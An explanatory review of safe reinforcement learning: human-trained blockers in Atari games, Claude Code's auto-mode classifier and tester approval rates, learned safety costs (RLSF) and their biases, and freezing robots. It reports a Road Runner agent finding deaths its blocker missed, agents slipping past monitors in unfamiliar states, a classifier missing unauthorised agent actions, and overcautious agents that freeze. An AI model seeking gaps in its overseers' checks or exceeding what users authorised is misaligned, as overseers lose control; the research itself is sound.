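$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 catastrophes took a little over four hours. Catastrophes were this common because an untrained agent often attempts them. After 200,000 frames, the agent attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous labelling, and 3,000 would have taken more than seven years.

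As catastrophes become rarer, the blocker's alarms also become less reliable. If it catches every catastrophe and wrongly stops 1% of safe actions, about 38% of its blocks are correct early in training, but only about 0.1% are correct once just one action in 100,000 would be catastrophic.

### Results in three games

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Human labelling | Catastrophes under the blocker |
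|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | About 4 hours | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | About 4 hours | None |
| Road Runner | The character dies on Level 1 | About 4.5 hours, plus 20 minutes of corrections | One death per 10,000 frames |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died about once every 200 frames, so the blocker made deaths 50 times rarer. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

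The researchers found no harm to the agents' scores. Agents with the blocker mastered Pong, did well at Space Invaders, and overall learned faster and earned much more reward than agents that were only penalised. This comparison somewhat overstates the blocker's advantage because, in Road Runner at least, the other agents' reward included the large penalties. The paper also gives no false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how often the blocker stopped the agents unnecessarily.

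Whatever the rate was, each false alarm hindered the agent only slightly. In Pong, the blocker replaced the action with a move upwards. In Space Invaders, it cancelled the shot but let the player keep moving. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, but it always had a move because the blocker never stopped the action it scored as least dangerous. The forbidden actions also did little to help the agent win. A skilled Space Invaders player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agent did not appear to do this.

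The researchers also picked catastrophes that someone can avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong often results from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, so a blocker that judges one action at a time would be much less able to prevent it.

Blocking caused one problem during labelling. The Space Invaders agent starts on the left, and once the overseer had blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the overseer got few examples of shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

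Handing over to the blocker saved a lot of work. The overseer labelled about 40,000 Space Invaders frames in four hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level of performance. The 2018 version gives a figure of 125 hours for full human supervision, but at the overseer's rate of 10,000 frames an hour, it would take 500 hours.

### Why Road Runner went worse

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's character. If the agent lets itself get caught and dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. The agent therefore had a reason to find deaths that the blocker would miss.

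The first blocker stopped the usual version of this trick and kept deaths low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote. This scene looked unlike the training examples, which is presumably why the blocker allowed it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

A lower threshold might not have helped, because the blocker would catch a new kind of death only if it scored that death higher than ordinary play, and a neural network can give an unfamiliar scene almost any score. The researchers instead looked through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and retrained the blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

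Those mistakes came from people who were paying attention to a simple game for a few hours, and other overseers do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The testers blocked 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, a blocker trained on labels like these would learn to let most dangers through, even if its threshold were set to catch everything labelled dangerous.

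Three years later, in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that a full handover to the blocker may be impossible in many domains, because agents meet some situations only late in training. The person would then have to keep watching throughout, or something would have to detect new situations and call them back.

Another option is to look for the gaps beforehand. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), contractors searched for passages describing injuries that a text filter would miss, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. Afterwards, contractors needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find another such passage with a software tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. The study also found that very conservative thresholds did not noticeably lower the quality of the text, probably because the language model could suggest another continuation.

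### A blocker with a model of its surroundings

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to train a good blocker from fewer labels. Their agent first learned a model that predicted the result of each action. It then planned by simulating random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the best one. A person blocked its unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps before the blocker took over. Later, an ordinary trial-and-error agent continued from the planner's successful runs.

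One of their tests was Island Navigation, in which an agent must cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into the water. The table compares a blocker trained on the planner's moves with one trained on an ordinary agent's moves. Accuracy is the share of all the blocker's verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of unsafe moves it caught.

| Labelled steps | Planner: accuracy | Planner: recall | Planner: false alarms | Ordinary agent: accuracy | Ordinary agent: recall | Ordinary agent: false alarms |
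|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 44% | 57% | 98% | 84% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 22% | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 22% | 78% | 96% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86% | 100% | 28% |

The false-alarm rates are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and recall by assuming that half the test moves were unsafe. That assumption fits the paper's precision figures. High recall means little by itself. After 750 steps, for example, the ordinary agent's blocker caught every unsafe move but also stopped about nine in ten safe ones. Prakash and colleagues think the planner produced better training data because it explored more randomly.

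Perfect recall on test data did not prevent accidents in training either. With the planner's 1,000-step blocker, the agent ended up in the water 22 times, compared with 100 times without a blocker. The researchers note that training a blocker for states the agent has never visited is very hard, a problem that also arose in Road Runner. False alarms did less harm. The agent reached the maximum reward faster with the blocker than without it, although the blocker wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of safe moves in the test. As in the Atari games, a block only made the agent pick another move.

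### How small false-alarm rates add up

False alarms cost far more if each one ends the episode. Let p be the chance that the system wrongly stops a safe step, and T the number of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use this formula to measure false stops over whole episodes.

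| False alarms per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt 63% of 1,000-step episodes. To interrupt only 5% of them, the blocker could wrongly stop only about one safe step in 20,000. Real errors are not fully independent. For example, a robot's blocker may misjudge only one particular doorway, but do so every time. Fewer episodes would then contain a false stop than this calculation predicts, but the robot would never get through that doorway.

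Misses add up in the same way. At one death per 10,000 frames, the improved Road Runner agent had a 63% chance of dying at least once in 10,000 frames.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. If each false alarm ended the session, about 55% of sessions with 200 such actions would end early. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Keeping false alarms low also lets more unauthorised actions through. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, while its fast first stage missed only 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5%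 of ordinary actions.

A system can also wait for more evidence before it intervenes. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a module to take over some interventions from human helpers while a real robot arm learned tasks such as folding a towel. The arm often passes through states that look bad only briefly, such as when it adjusts its grip, so the module acts only if progress has stalled over several steps. It then steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier run. People controlled the arm for 14.6% of steps instead of 34.3%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. However, the module detects stalled progress rather than danger, and people still handle rare or unsafe failures.

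### False stops and missed stops

Pronovost and colleagues also tested how an overseer's mistakes affect an agent's learning. Their agent had to land a simulated spacecraft, and an automated expert pressed an emergency stop when an action was much worse than the best one available. They compared their own method, RIFT, with an earlier one, RLIF. RLIF trains the agent only to avoid stops. RIFT also penalises it for straying from an existing policy that has some skill at the task. The table gives the share of successful landings after training, when the expert could no longer stop the agent.

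| Errors by the overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| False stop in 60% of episodes | 56% | 95% |
| False stop in 90% of episodes | 67% | 91% |
| False stop in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results varied by around 20 percentage points either way, so its rises and falls mean little. RIFT performed well until almost every episode contained a false stop. False stops are measured per episode and missed stops per step, which hides how much less tolerant RIFT is of false stops. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a false-alarm rate of only 0.46% per step gives a 99% chance of at least one false stop. RIFT could therefore cope with an overseer who missed 99 of every 100 steps that called for a stop, but would struggle with one who wrongly stopped one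 safe step in 200.

Missed stops only weaken the training signal. If the overseer misses 90% of bad steps, the average penalty for them falls to a tenth of its full size but still discourages the same actions. A false stop, however, ends the episode, so the agent can't learn from anything that would have followed. A lander stopped in mid-air, for example, gets no experience of landing.

How the algorithm records a stop also matters. If it treats the stop as the end of the episode, the agent loses all later reward and learns to avoid stops above all else. Landings fell sharply under this setting even when the stop itself carried no penalty. The researchers therefore have the algorithm estimate the value of what would have come next.

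All this concerns how well the agent learns in a simulator, where a missed stop harms nobody. With a real vehicle, a missed stop allows the kind of accident Saunders and colleagues set out to prevent, so it could easily be worse than an unnecessary stop, even though the agent learns more from it.

Agents can become too cautious even when the overseer makes no mistakes. In another test, the expert stopped the agent only if the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, much as the Space Invaders agent had stayed to the left of its barrier. They avoided the stops but did not land. Changing the threshold would not have prevented this kind of freezing, because every stop had been correct.

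## Safety labels on whole trajectories: an overestimated cost and a loosened limit

The overseers in the Atari experiments judged every action that an agent proposed. A person can cover far more behaviour by watching a whole run and saying only whether anything unsafe happened, but this label doesn't show which moments were unsafe. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which Chirra and colleagues developed for their driving and robot tasks, learns a cost for each moment from these labels.

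Labeling whole episodes can take far fewer labels than labeling every step. In the Point Goal task, RLSF used a separate label for each of the 1,000 steps in about 7,900 episodes, or about 7.9 million labels. At one second per label, a person would need three months without a break. In the Car Circle task, RLSF used one label per episode, about 1,060 in total. However, labeling whole episodes makes the learned cost too high.

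### How one label spreads over a stretch

The evaluator first sees a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in an episode. RLSF then divides it into segments of equal length, from a single step to the whole episode, and the evaluator labels each one. A segment is labeled unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to apply it more consistently than one based on the number of unsafe moments or on a general impression.

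RLSF gives every state the label of its stretch and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual states. This avoids the more obvious method, which is to estimate each state's chance of being safe and multiply the estimates to get the chance that the whole stretch is safe. Over long stretches, that product shrinks to almost nothing. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.7%. When the researchers trained a model this way, its updates quickly exploded or vanished.

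Let d_g be how often a state appears in stretches labelled safe, and d_b how often it appears in stretches labelled unsafe. The best possible classifier would estimate the chance that the state is safe as

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

RLSF treats the state as unsafe if this estimate is below one half. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway 10 times in safe stretches and 15 times in unsafe ones, because it often hits a vase in the next room. The doorway is harmless, but its estimate is 10/25, or 0.4, so RLSF marks it as unsafe and every later visit adds 1 to the agent's cost.

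Longer stretches make this mistake more common. Suppose 1% of steps are unsafe, independently of each other. For a safe state in a stretch of 10 steps, the chance that the other nine are all safe is 91%. That chance falls to just under half at 70 steps, where a typical safe state starts to count as unsafe, and to below 1% at 500 steps. Real violations tend to cluster, which leaves more stretches without any, so stretches could be somewhat longer before a typical safe state counted as unsafe.

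With one label per episode, the problem can affect even the robot's starting position. If the robot always starts in the same position and 60% of its episodes contain a violation, the estimated probability that this position is safe is 0.4. RLSF then assigns a cost to being there, whatever the robot does next.

### Why the learned cost errs upwards

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a truly unsafe state never appears in a stretch labelled safe. Its d_g is zero, so its estimate is zero and RLSF always marks it as unsafe. The only possible error is to mark a safe state as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues use this to calculate the bias, b, for any fixed policy. Leaving out the discount they apply to later steps, it is

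$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{learned cost}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{true cost}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{steps in safe states where } d_b > d_g]$$

**Overestimation bias** is a cost model's tendency to score safe behaviour as more dangerous than it is. Here, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, because the number of safe steps counted as unsafe can't be negative. Any policy that meets the limit on learned cost therefore also meets it on true cost. For example, if the limit is 25 and a policy has a learned cost of 25, of which 15 comes from harmless doorways, its true cost is 10.

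Because of this guarantee, the agent avoids useful safe states or uses up an allowance on them that was meant for real dangers. If every route to the goal goes through such states, the agent may get stuck.

The proof also assumes sufficient feedback, meaning that every state appears in the labelled data. For a state that never appeared, the formula divides zero by zero. The neural network RLSF uses in practice will still give that state a score. That score may be too low, as it was when the Road Runner agent found an unfamiliar corner of the screen. To reduce this risk, RLSF selects episodes for labelling if they contain enough new states. But an episode of familiar states gets no new label, even if the cost model is wrong about them.

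The labels also have to be correct. Suppose a robot hits a vase in 20 stretches and the evaluator overlooks 12 of the collisions. If nothing else goes wrong in those 12 stretches, they are labeled safe. The collision state then gets a safety estimate of 12/20, or 0.6, and RLSF marks it as safe. The learned cost can then be lower than the true cost, and the guarantee fails.

### The threshold of one half

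A threshold of one half treats both errors as equally bad. A designer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad might apply the expected-cost rule and mark a state as unsafe whenever its estimate falls below 0.9. This would add caution to a cost that is already overestimated. For example, a harmless state that appeared in 85 safe stretches and 15 unsafe ones would count as unsafe.

The expected-cost rule doesn't fit here because the estimate is the share of a state's appearances that were in stretches where nothing went wrong, rather than the probability that the state is safe. If the labels are reliable, a single appearance in a safe stretch proves that a state is safe. The designer could then mark as unsafe only the states that never appear in a safe stretch, which would label the doorway safe without missing any unsafe state in the data.

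A higher threshold on this estimate mainly protects against dangers that the evaluator overlooked. If the evaluator overlooks one in ten, truly unsafe states should have estimates of about 0.1 or less. A threshold of 0.3 would still catch most of them and would count the doorway, with its estimate of 0.4, as safe. A threshold of 0.5 protects against an evaluator who overlooks almost half of all dangers. Some people overlook even more, and paid testers of Claude Code approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

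### Results in simulation

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks, seven of which used one label per episode. The table shows six of those. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for going around a circle but must stay between two boundaries. In Blocked Swimmer, the robot must not swim past a line, and the last three tasks have a speed limit. The cost limit was zero throughout.

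| Task | Reward, true cost known | Reward, learned cost | Unsafe steps, true cost known | Unsafe steps, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.26 | 36.42 | 0.40% | 1.90% |
| Car Circle | 14.34 | 9.37 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 22.62 | 16.09 | 3.91% | 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Hopper | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |

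RLSF earned between 65% (on Car Circle) and 94% of the comparison reward. The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figures are averages over six seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers), while the other figures come from the single best run of a standard method that was given the true cost. Even with a perfect cost model, RLSF's average would probably be lower than that best run.

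Overestimation can't explain every shortfall. When every step has a label, the proof gives a bias of zero, yet RLSF still fell short in Point Push, where a robot has to push a block to a goal. It earned a reward of 2.68, against 6.00 for the best run with the true cost. It wasn't unusually cautious, since it used 30.51 of its allowed 35 units of cost.

A smaller experiment offers a fairer comparison, because both results are averages over three seeds. The researchers used the cost model learned in Point Circle, without further labels, to train a four-legged robot on the same task. The robot earned a reward of 2.00 with the transferred cost and 2.69 with the true cost, and 0.18% and 0.63% of its steps, respectively, were unsafe. An overestimated cost should produce this combination of lower reward and fewer unsafe steps, although three seeds are few.

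The guarantee may not hold in practice. In Point Circle, with a limit of zero, RLSF's agent still took about 9 or 10 unsafe steps in each 500-step episode, compared with 2 in the best run with the true cost. The proof covers only policies that meet the learned limit, and training doesn't always produce one. The neural network may also have scored some unsafe states as safe.

### Tests by other researchers

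Li and colleagues trained RLSF on labelled stretches and found much larger losses of reward in tasks with obstacles. In Goal, where a robot has to reach a target without hitting anything, RLSF earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.50 with the true cost, and incurred only 8.20 of the 20 units of cost it was allowed. In Push, it earned 1.07, compared with 4.77. In three tasks with speed limits, it earned about 80% of the reward earned with the true cost.

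Obstacles cause more trouble because contact with them is brief. A robot may touch a vase for a few steps out of 1,000, so nearly all the states in an unsafe stretch are harmless. Chirra and colleagues had already found that longer stretches in Point Goal increased the overestimation and lowered performance, so they chose to label every step in the Goal and Push tasks. Li and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against using long stretches in such tasks than against RLSF with labels for single steps.

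In another test, RLSF erred in both directions. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) compared it with a new method that doesn't need to know the cost limit. With a limit of 25, RLSF's agent had an average cost of 1.6 in the easier version of Point Circle and earned 90% of the reward of an agent trained on the true cost. In Walker2d, its cost was 0.3 and it earned slightly more than the agent trained on the true cost. An agent that stays far below the limit loses little reward if the forbidden states are not much use for earning it.

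In the easier version of Car Circle, however, RLSF's average cost was 33.8, well over the limit. The standard deviation across eight seeds was 41.7, so a few very bad runs probably explain much of the high average. The labels may also have contributed. Every 20 steps, a script checked whether the total cost so far was within the limit, so an episode could include many unsafe steps and still get a safe label. RLSF's proof requires any stretch containing an unsafe step to be labeled unsafe, and without that rule the learned cost can be too low.

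### Loosening the cost limit

Chirra and colleagues tried to correct the overestimation by raising the cost limit. If a designer knew the bias b, raising the limit from d to d + b would remove the excess caution and keep the guarantee. Since nobody knows b in advance, they add a constant, δ, chosen by trial. A policy that meets the new limit satisfies

$$\text{true cost} = \text{learned cost} - b \le d + \delta - b$$

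The right-hand side is at most d only if δ is at most b. Suppose the original limit d is 25 and the bias b is 15. With a δ of 10, the true cost can be at most 20. With a δ of 20, it can reach 30, which exceeds the original limit.

The researchers tested several values of δ in Car Circle, where the overestimation seemed large. Performance improved, with higher values working better. They acknowledge that the method no longer guarantees safety and that someone has to tune δ. Tuning is easy in a simulator that reports the true cost, but RLSF is meant for tasks where nobody has written that cost down.

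The bias b also depends on the policy, because it counts that policy's visits to safe states misjudged as unsafe. Suppose a designer raises the limit from 0 to 10 so that a robot can pass through the harmless doorway. RLSF assigns the same cost of 1 to entering the doorway and to hitting a vase, so the robot will use its allowance wherever it gains the most reward. If the quickest route avoids the doorway and breaks ten vases, b is zero for the new policy and all ten units of cost are real damage. A value of δ that looked safe for the old, cautious policy can therefore be unsafe for the new policy that results from using it.

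Changing the threshold would be more precise in this example. The doorway has an estimate of 0.4 and the collision with the vase has an estimate of 0, so a threshold of 0.3 penalizes the collision but not the doorway. This works only if the labels are good enough to keep the two estimates apart. It also doesn't help with a safe state that appears only in unsafe stretches, such as the last step before an unavoidable collision, because that state's estimate is also 0.

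### Predicted costs that are too low

Constrained reinforcement learning has another source of error, which usually works in the opposite direction. Besides the cost of each step, many training methods use a model that predicts the agent's future cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that these predictions are often too low. They compared the predictions of two standard methods with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes, and in several tasks the predictions were consistently lower. The methods received the exact cost of every step, so the underestimates did not come from labeling errors.

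The error arises because the agent looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each prediction is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Training then uses these low values as targets for earlier states, and the error builds up. High-cost states can look safe, which draws the agent towards them.

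Others have found the same problem. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that a method that reuses data from earlier policies severely underestimated cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) names errors in predicted cost as one cause of safety violations in such methods. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the underestimation in agents that learn from a fixed set of data. It also explains that the error matters more for cost than for reward, because reward predictions only have to rank the actions correctly, while a cost prediction that is too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

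A common remedy is to train several cost predictors and use their average plus a margin that grows with their disagreement. The margin reduces violations but also rules out some safe policies. A fixed margin seems to work less well. When Gao and colleagues added a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate, the agent earned less reward, and it broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3.

The paper's method, MICE, stores unsafe states from the previous round of training and raises the cost only of states that resemble them. When predicted costs exceed those the agent actually incurs, MICE reduces the increase. Across eight simulated tasks with six seeds each, it greatly reduced violations during training, and its rewards were generally similar to or better than those of the other methods.

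An agent trained with RLSF could learn a cost that is too high for each step and also predict too little future cost. These errors may partly cancel out. If a designer raises the limit to correct only for the first error, the agent may lose the margin that was protecting it from the second. Raising the limit is safe only if the combined error is an overestimate, and only by as much as that overestimate.

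### Measuring the direction of the bias

One way to check whether a cost model overestimates or underestimates danger is to collect some new labels on the agent's current behaviour. Li and colleagues do this while training their cost model. They compare the share of episodes that the model marks as unsafe with the share that the evaluator does. If the model marks 40 out of 100 and the evaluator marks 15, the model is overestimating danger. Their method then adjusts how strongly training pushes up the scores of unsafe episodes.

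In the Goal task, with a limit of 20, the agent's true cost was 22.70 when the cost model was trained only once, beforehand. When the model was also updated with new labels, the true cost fell to 18.50, and the reward fell only slightly, from 24.79 to 23.41. These updates used 2,000 labels, on top of 18,000 for the first stage.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler correction for a cost model that underestimates danger. They trained the agent with limits of 18, 15 or 10 instead of 20, which is the reverse of adding δ. The true cost fell, but the agent gave up more reward for its safety than it did with their corrected model. In real use, the designer would also have to guess how far to lower the limit.

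Comparing shares can also mislead, because a model can mark the right number of episodes but the wrong ones, and a result for the current policy may not hold for the next. A designer who loosens the limit would need to do it in small steps and collect new labels after each one.

### Labels from people

Nearly all these results use labels from scripts, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would be noisier. Low and colleagues ran a small test in which a person watched a simulated two-legged robot and marked each run as unsafe if the robot fell within 150 steps. Each method trained on 100 labelled runs per seed, with three seeds and no other reward. The robot stayed upright in 50% of test runs with RLSF and 66.7% with Low and colleagues' method, a difference of only five runs out of 30 per method. A fall is also easy to see, so the test is weak evidence about labels for reckless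 driving, and it didn't measure whether the learned cost was too high or too low.

They also tested their method with random errors in simulated labels, again with a limit of 25.

| Share of wrong labels | Hopper: cost | Hopper: reward | CarRun: cost | CarRun: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 1,426 | 21.4 | 566 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 1,344 | 17.8 | 544 |
| 10% | 27.3 | 1,373 | 11.7 | 532 |
| 20% | 49.0 | 1,310 | 27.4 | 457 |

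Low and colleagues argue that their method tends to become more cautious as labels get worse. The CarRun results fit this with up to 10% of labels wrong, but in Hopper the average cost exceeded the limit with only 5% wrong. The results vary a lot between seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a designer can't assume that human labeling mistakes will make an agent either safer or more dangerous.

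People can also give a more informative label with little extra effort. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot and stops it when it first becomes unsafe. The label then applies to the state where the robot stopped, not to the harmless states before it. A warning system raises an alarm when the robot gets close to states like the ones where it was stopped. It sets its threshold with a form of conformal prediction, so that on average it misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs.

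In one simulated test, a drone flew towards a goal among obstacles that its controller didn't know about. A collision ended the flight automatically, so no person was involved. Without the warning system, the drone crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers used 25 crashes, together with safe flights, to set up the system and allowed it to miss 20% of crashes, which would be about 10% of all flights. With it, none of the 50 test flights ended in a collision, which was better than the target. Allowing fewer misses can bring more false alarms, but using safe flights as well as crashes reduced them.

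The researchers also used human labels, given on videos of a drone that had to steer through a gate and during flights with a real drone. A person may stop the robot early, when a collision looks likely, and the system then learns that person's level of caution. The guarantee covers the states where the person would have stopped the robot, which may be well short of real danger. A very low miss rate would therefore add a second safety margin to the one already in the labels.

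## Agents that stand still: the guarded maze and the freezing robot

Standing still rarely breaks a safety rule, so under a strict enough cost limit, an agent can do best by standing still much of the time. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route that earns a reward of 10 at a safety cost of 4, and a slow route that earns 6 at a cost of 1. It can also stay where it is, with no reward and no safety cost. The limit applies to the average over many trips, so the robot can mix these options.

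| Cost limit | Best mix | Average reward | Reward lost per unit of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Always the fast route | 10 | 0 |
| 2.5 | Half fast, half slow | 8 | 4/3 |
| 0.5 | Half slow, half staying put | 3 | 6 |

At a limit of 0.5, the robot stays put on every other trip even though its training worked perfectly, because no other policy within the limit earns more.

The last column is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that training puts on safety cost. At the best policy, it also equals the reward lost per unit of cost avoided. Between limits of 4 and 1, tightening makes the robot replace fast trips with slow ones, and each replacement lowers reward by 4 units and cost by 3. Below 1, the robot can reduce cost only by cancelling slow trips, which loses 6 units of reward for each unit of cost avoided. A designer can therefore read the multiplier after training and judge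 whether avoiding one more unit of harm is worth that much reward. If it isn't, the limit is too strict.

Now suppose the cost model scores each route 1 too high, so the fast route appears to cost 5 and the slow one 2. At a limit of 0.5, the robot takes the slow route on only a quarter of its trips and earns 1.5. Its true cost is 0.25, half the limit. At a limit of 2.5, the same error lowers the reward only from 8 to about 6.7. The multiplier also falls misleadingly to 3, although the robot still gives up 6 units of reward for each unit of real harm it avoids.

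If the model also gave staying put a cost of 1, no policy could meet the limit of 0.5. Training would keep raising the multiplier until the reward had almost no effect on the policy.

### Robots in crowds

The term "freezing" comes from research on robots that move among people. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how, when a crowd becomes too complex for a robot's planning software, the software rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although there is usually a way through.

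Other researchers had mostly blamed uncertainty for the freezing. A planner has to predict where each person will be over the next few seconds. The further ahead it looks, the larger the area where each person might be, and soon these areas cover the whole room. The usual remedies were to model how individuals walk more accurately or to cap the uncertainty. Trautman and Krause argued that neither fixed the real fault, which was that the planner assumed people would not make way for the robot. People in a crowd constantly adjust their paths to let each other through.

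Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), shows why even perfect predictions of each person's path would not keep a robot from freezing. If people's paths are fixed and the room stays the same size, each extra person leaves less free floor, and eventually no gap is wide enough for the robot. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force it into a long detour. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies overly cautious predictions as one cause of freezing, but concludes that a robot also needs a model of how people and robots avoid each other.

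Trautman's planner predicts the robot's path and people's paths together, so its predictions have both sides giving some room. He rejected the simpler assumption that everyone will get out of the robot's way, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. If someone does not make way, new observations outweigh the prediction of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

He tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a slow robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision looked imminent. With a planner that ignored cooperation, 80 of 126 runs (63%) were unsafe, compared with 21 of 108 (19%) with the cooperative planner.

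However, the planner that ignored cooperation had a much larger share of its runs in dense crowds. Reweighting the cooperative planner's results to match those densities raises its unsafe share to about 32%, which makes it roughly twice as safe rather than three times. The cooperative planner failed in all five of its runs in the densest crowds. Trautman also decided himself when to stop the robot, which leaves some room for bias.

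Excess caution made this robot less safe as well as less useful. The planner that ignored cooperation often made the robot creep along the walls to avoid people, but the robot's steering was too imprecise to do this safely. A looser threshold would probably not have solved the problem, because the planner could not predict which people would make way.

### Three causes of freezing

An agent may freeze because its limit is too strict, because its cost model overestimates danger, or because it has never explored a safe route. The delivery robot can freeze for any of these reasons. Suppose it has an exact cost model but has never tried the slow route. At a limit of 0.5, it can take the fast route on only one trip in eight, which earns 1.25.

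| Situation at a limit of 0.5 | Reward | True cost | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact costs, all routes known | 3 | 0.5 | A higher limit, if the extra harm is acceptable |
| Both routes scored 1 too high | 1.5 | 0.25 | A better cost model |
| Slow route never tried | 1.25 | 0.5 | Exploring the slow route |

In each case, an observer sees a robot that is idle much of the time. Measuring the true cost shows when it has been overestimated, because the robot is using only half its allowance. Safety labels on whole trajectories can produce this pattern. Telling a strict limit from a missing route is harder, because nobody has measured the reward the missing route would bring.

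The difference matters because raising the limit is a poor remedy for missing exploration. If the limit rises to 1, a robot that knows the slow route takes it every time and earns 6, while a robot that doesn't know the slow route takes the fast one a quarter of the time and earns 2.5. The designer has then accepted twice as much harm for a robot that still stays put three times out of four.

Overestimated costs can also lead to missing exploration, as can a blocker's false stops, because both keep the agent away from safe routes.

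### Limiting the worst episodes

Designers who want to prevent rare disasters, which a limit on the average cost allows, often limit the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) instead. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, describe it as the expected result in the worst share, α, of runs. For a safety cost C, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{VaR}_x(C)\,dx$$

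VaR_x, the value at risk, is the lowest cost that the agent exceeds in at most a fraction x of episodes. With 100 episodes and α set to 0.05, CVaR is the average cost of the five worst episodes.

A limit on CVaR can be far stricter than the same limit on the average. With an average limit of 0.5, the delivery robot could take the slow route on half its trips. But each of those trips costs 1, so the worst 5% of all trips would also average 1. To bring that average down to 0.5, the robot would have to limit the slow route to 2.5% of its trips, and its reward would fall from 3 to 0.15.

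### The guarded maze

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues designed a small maze to test agents that try to avoid bad outcomes (*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random amount that averages 32 points. A longer path avoids the zone.

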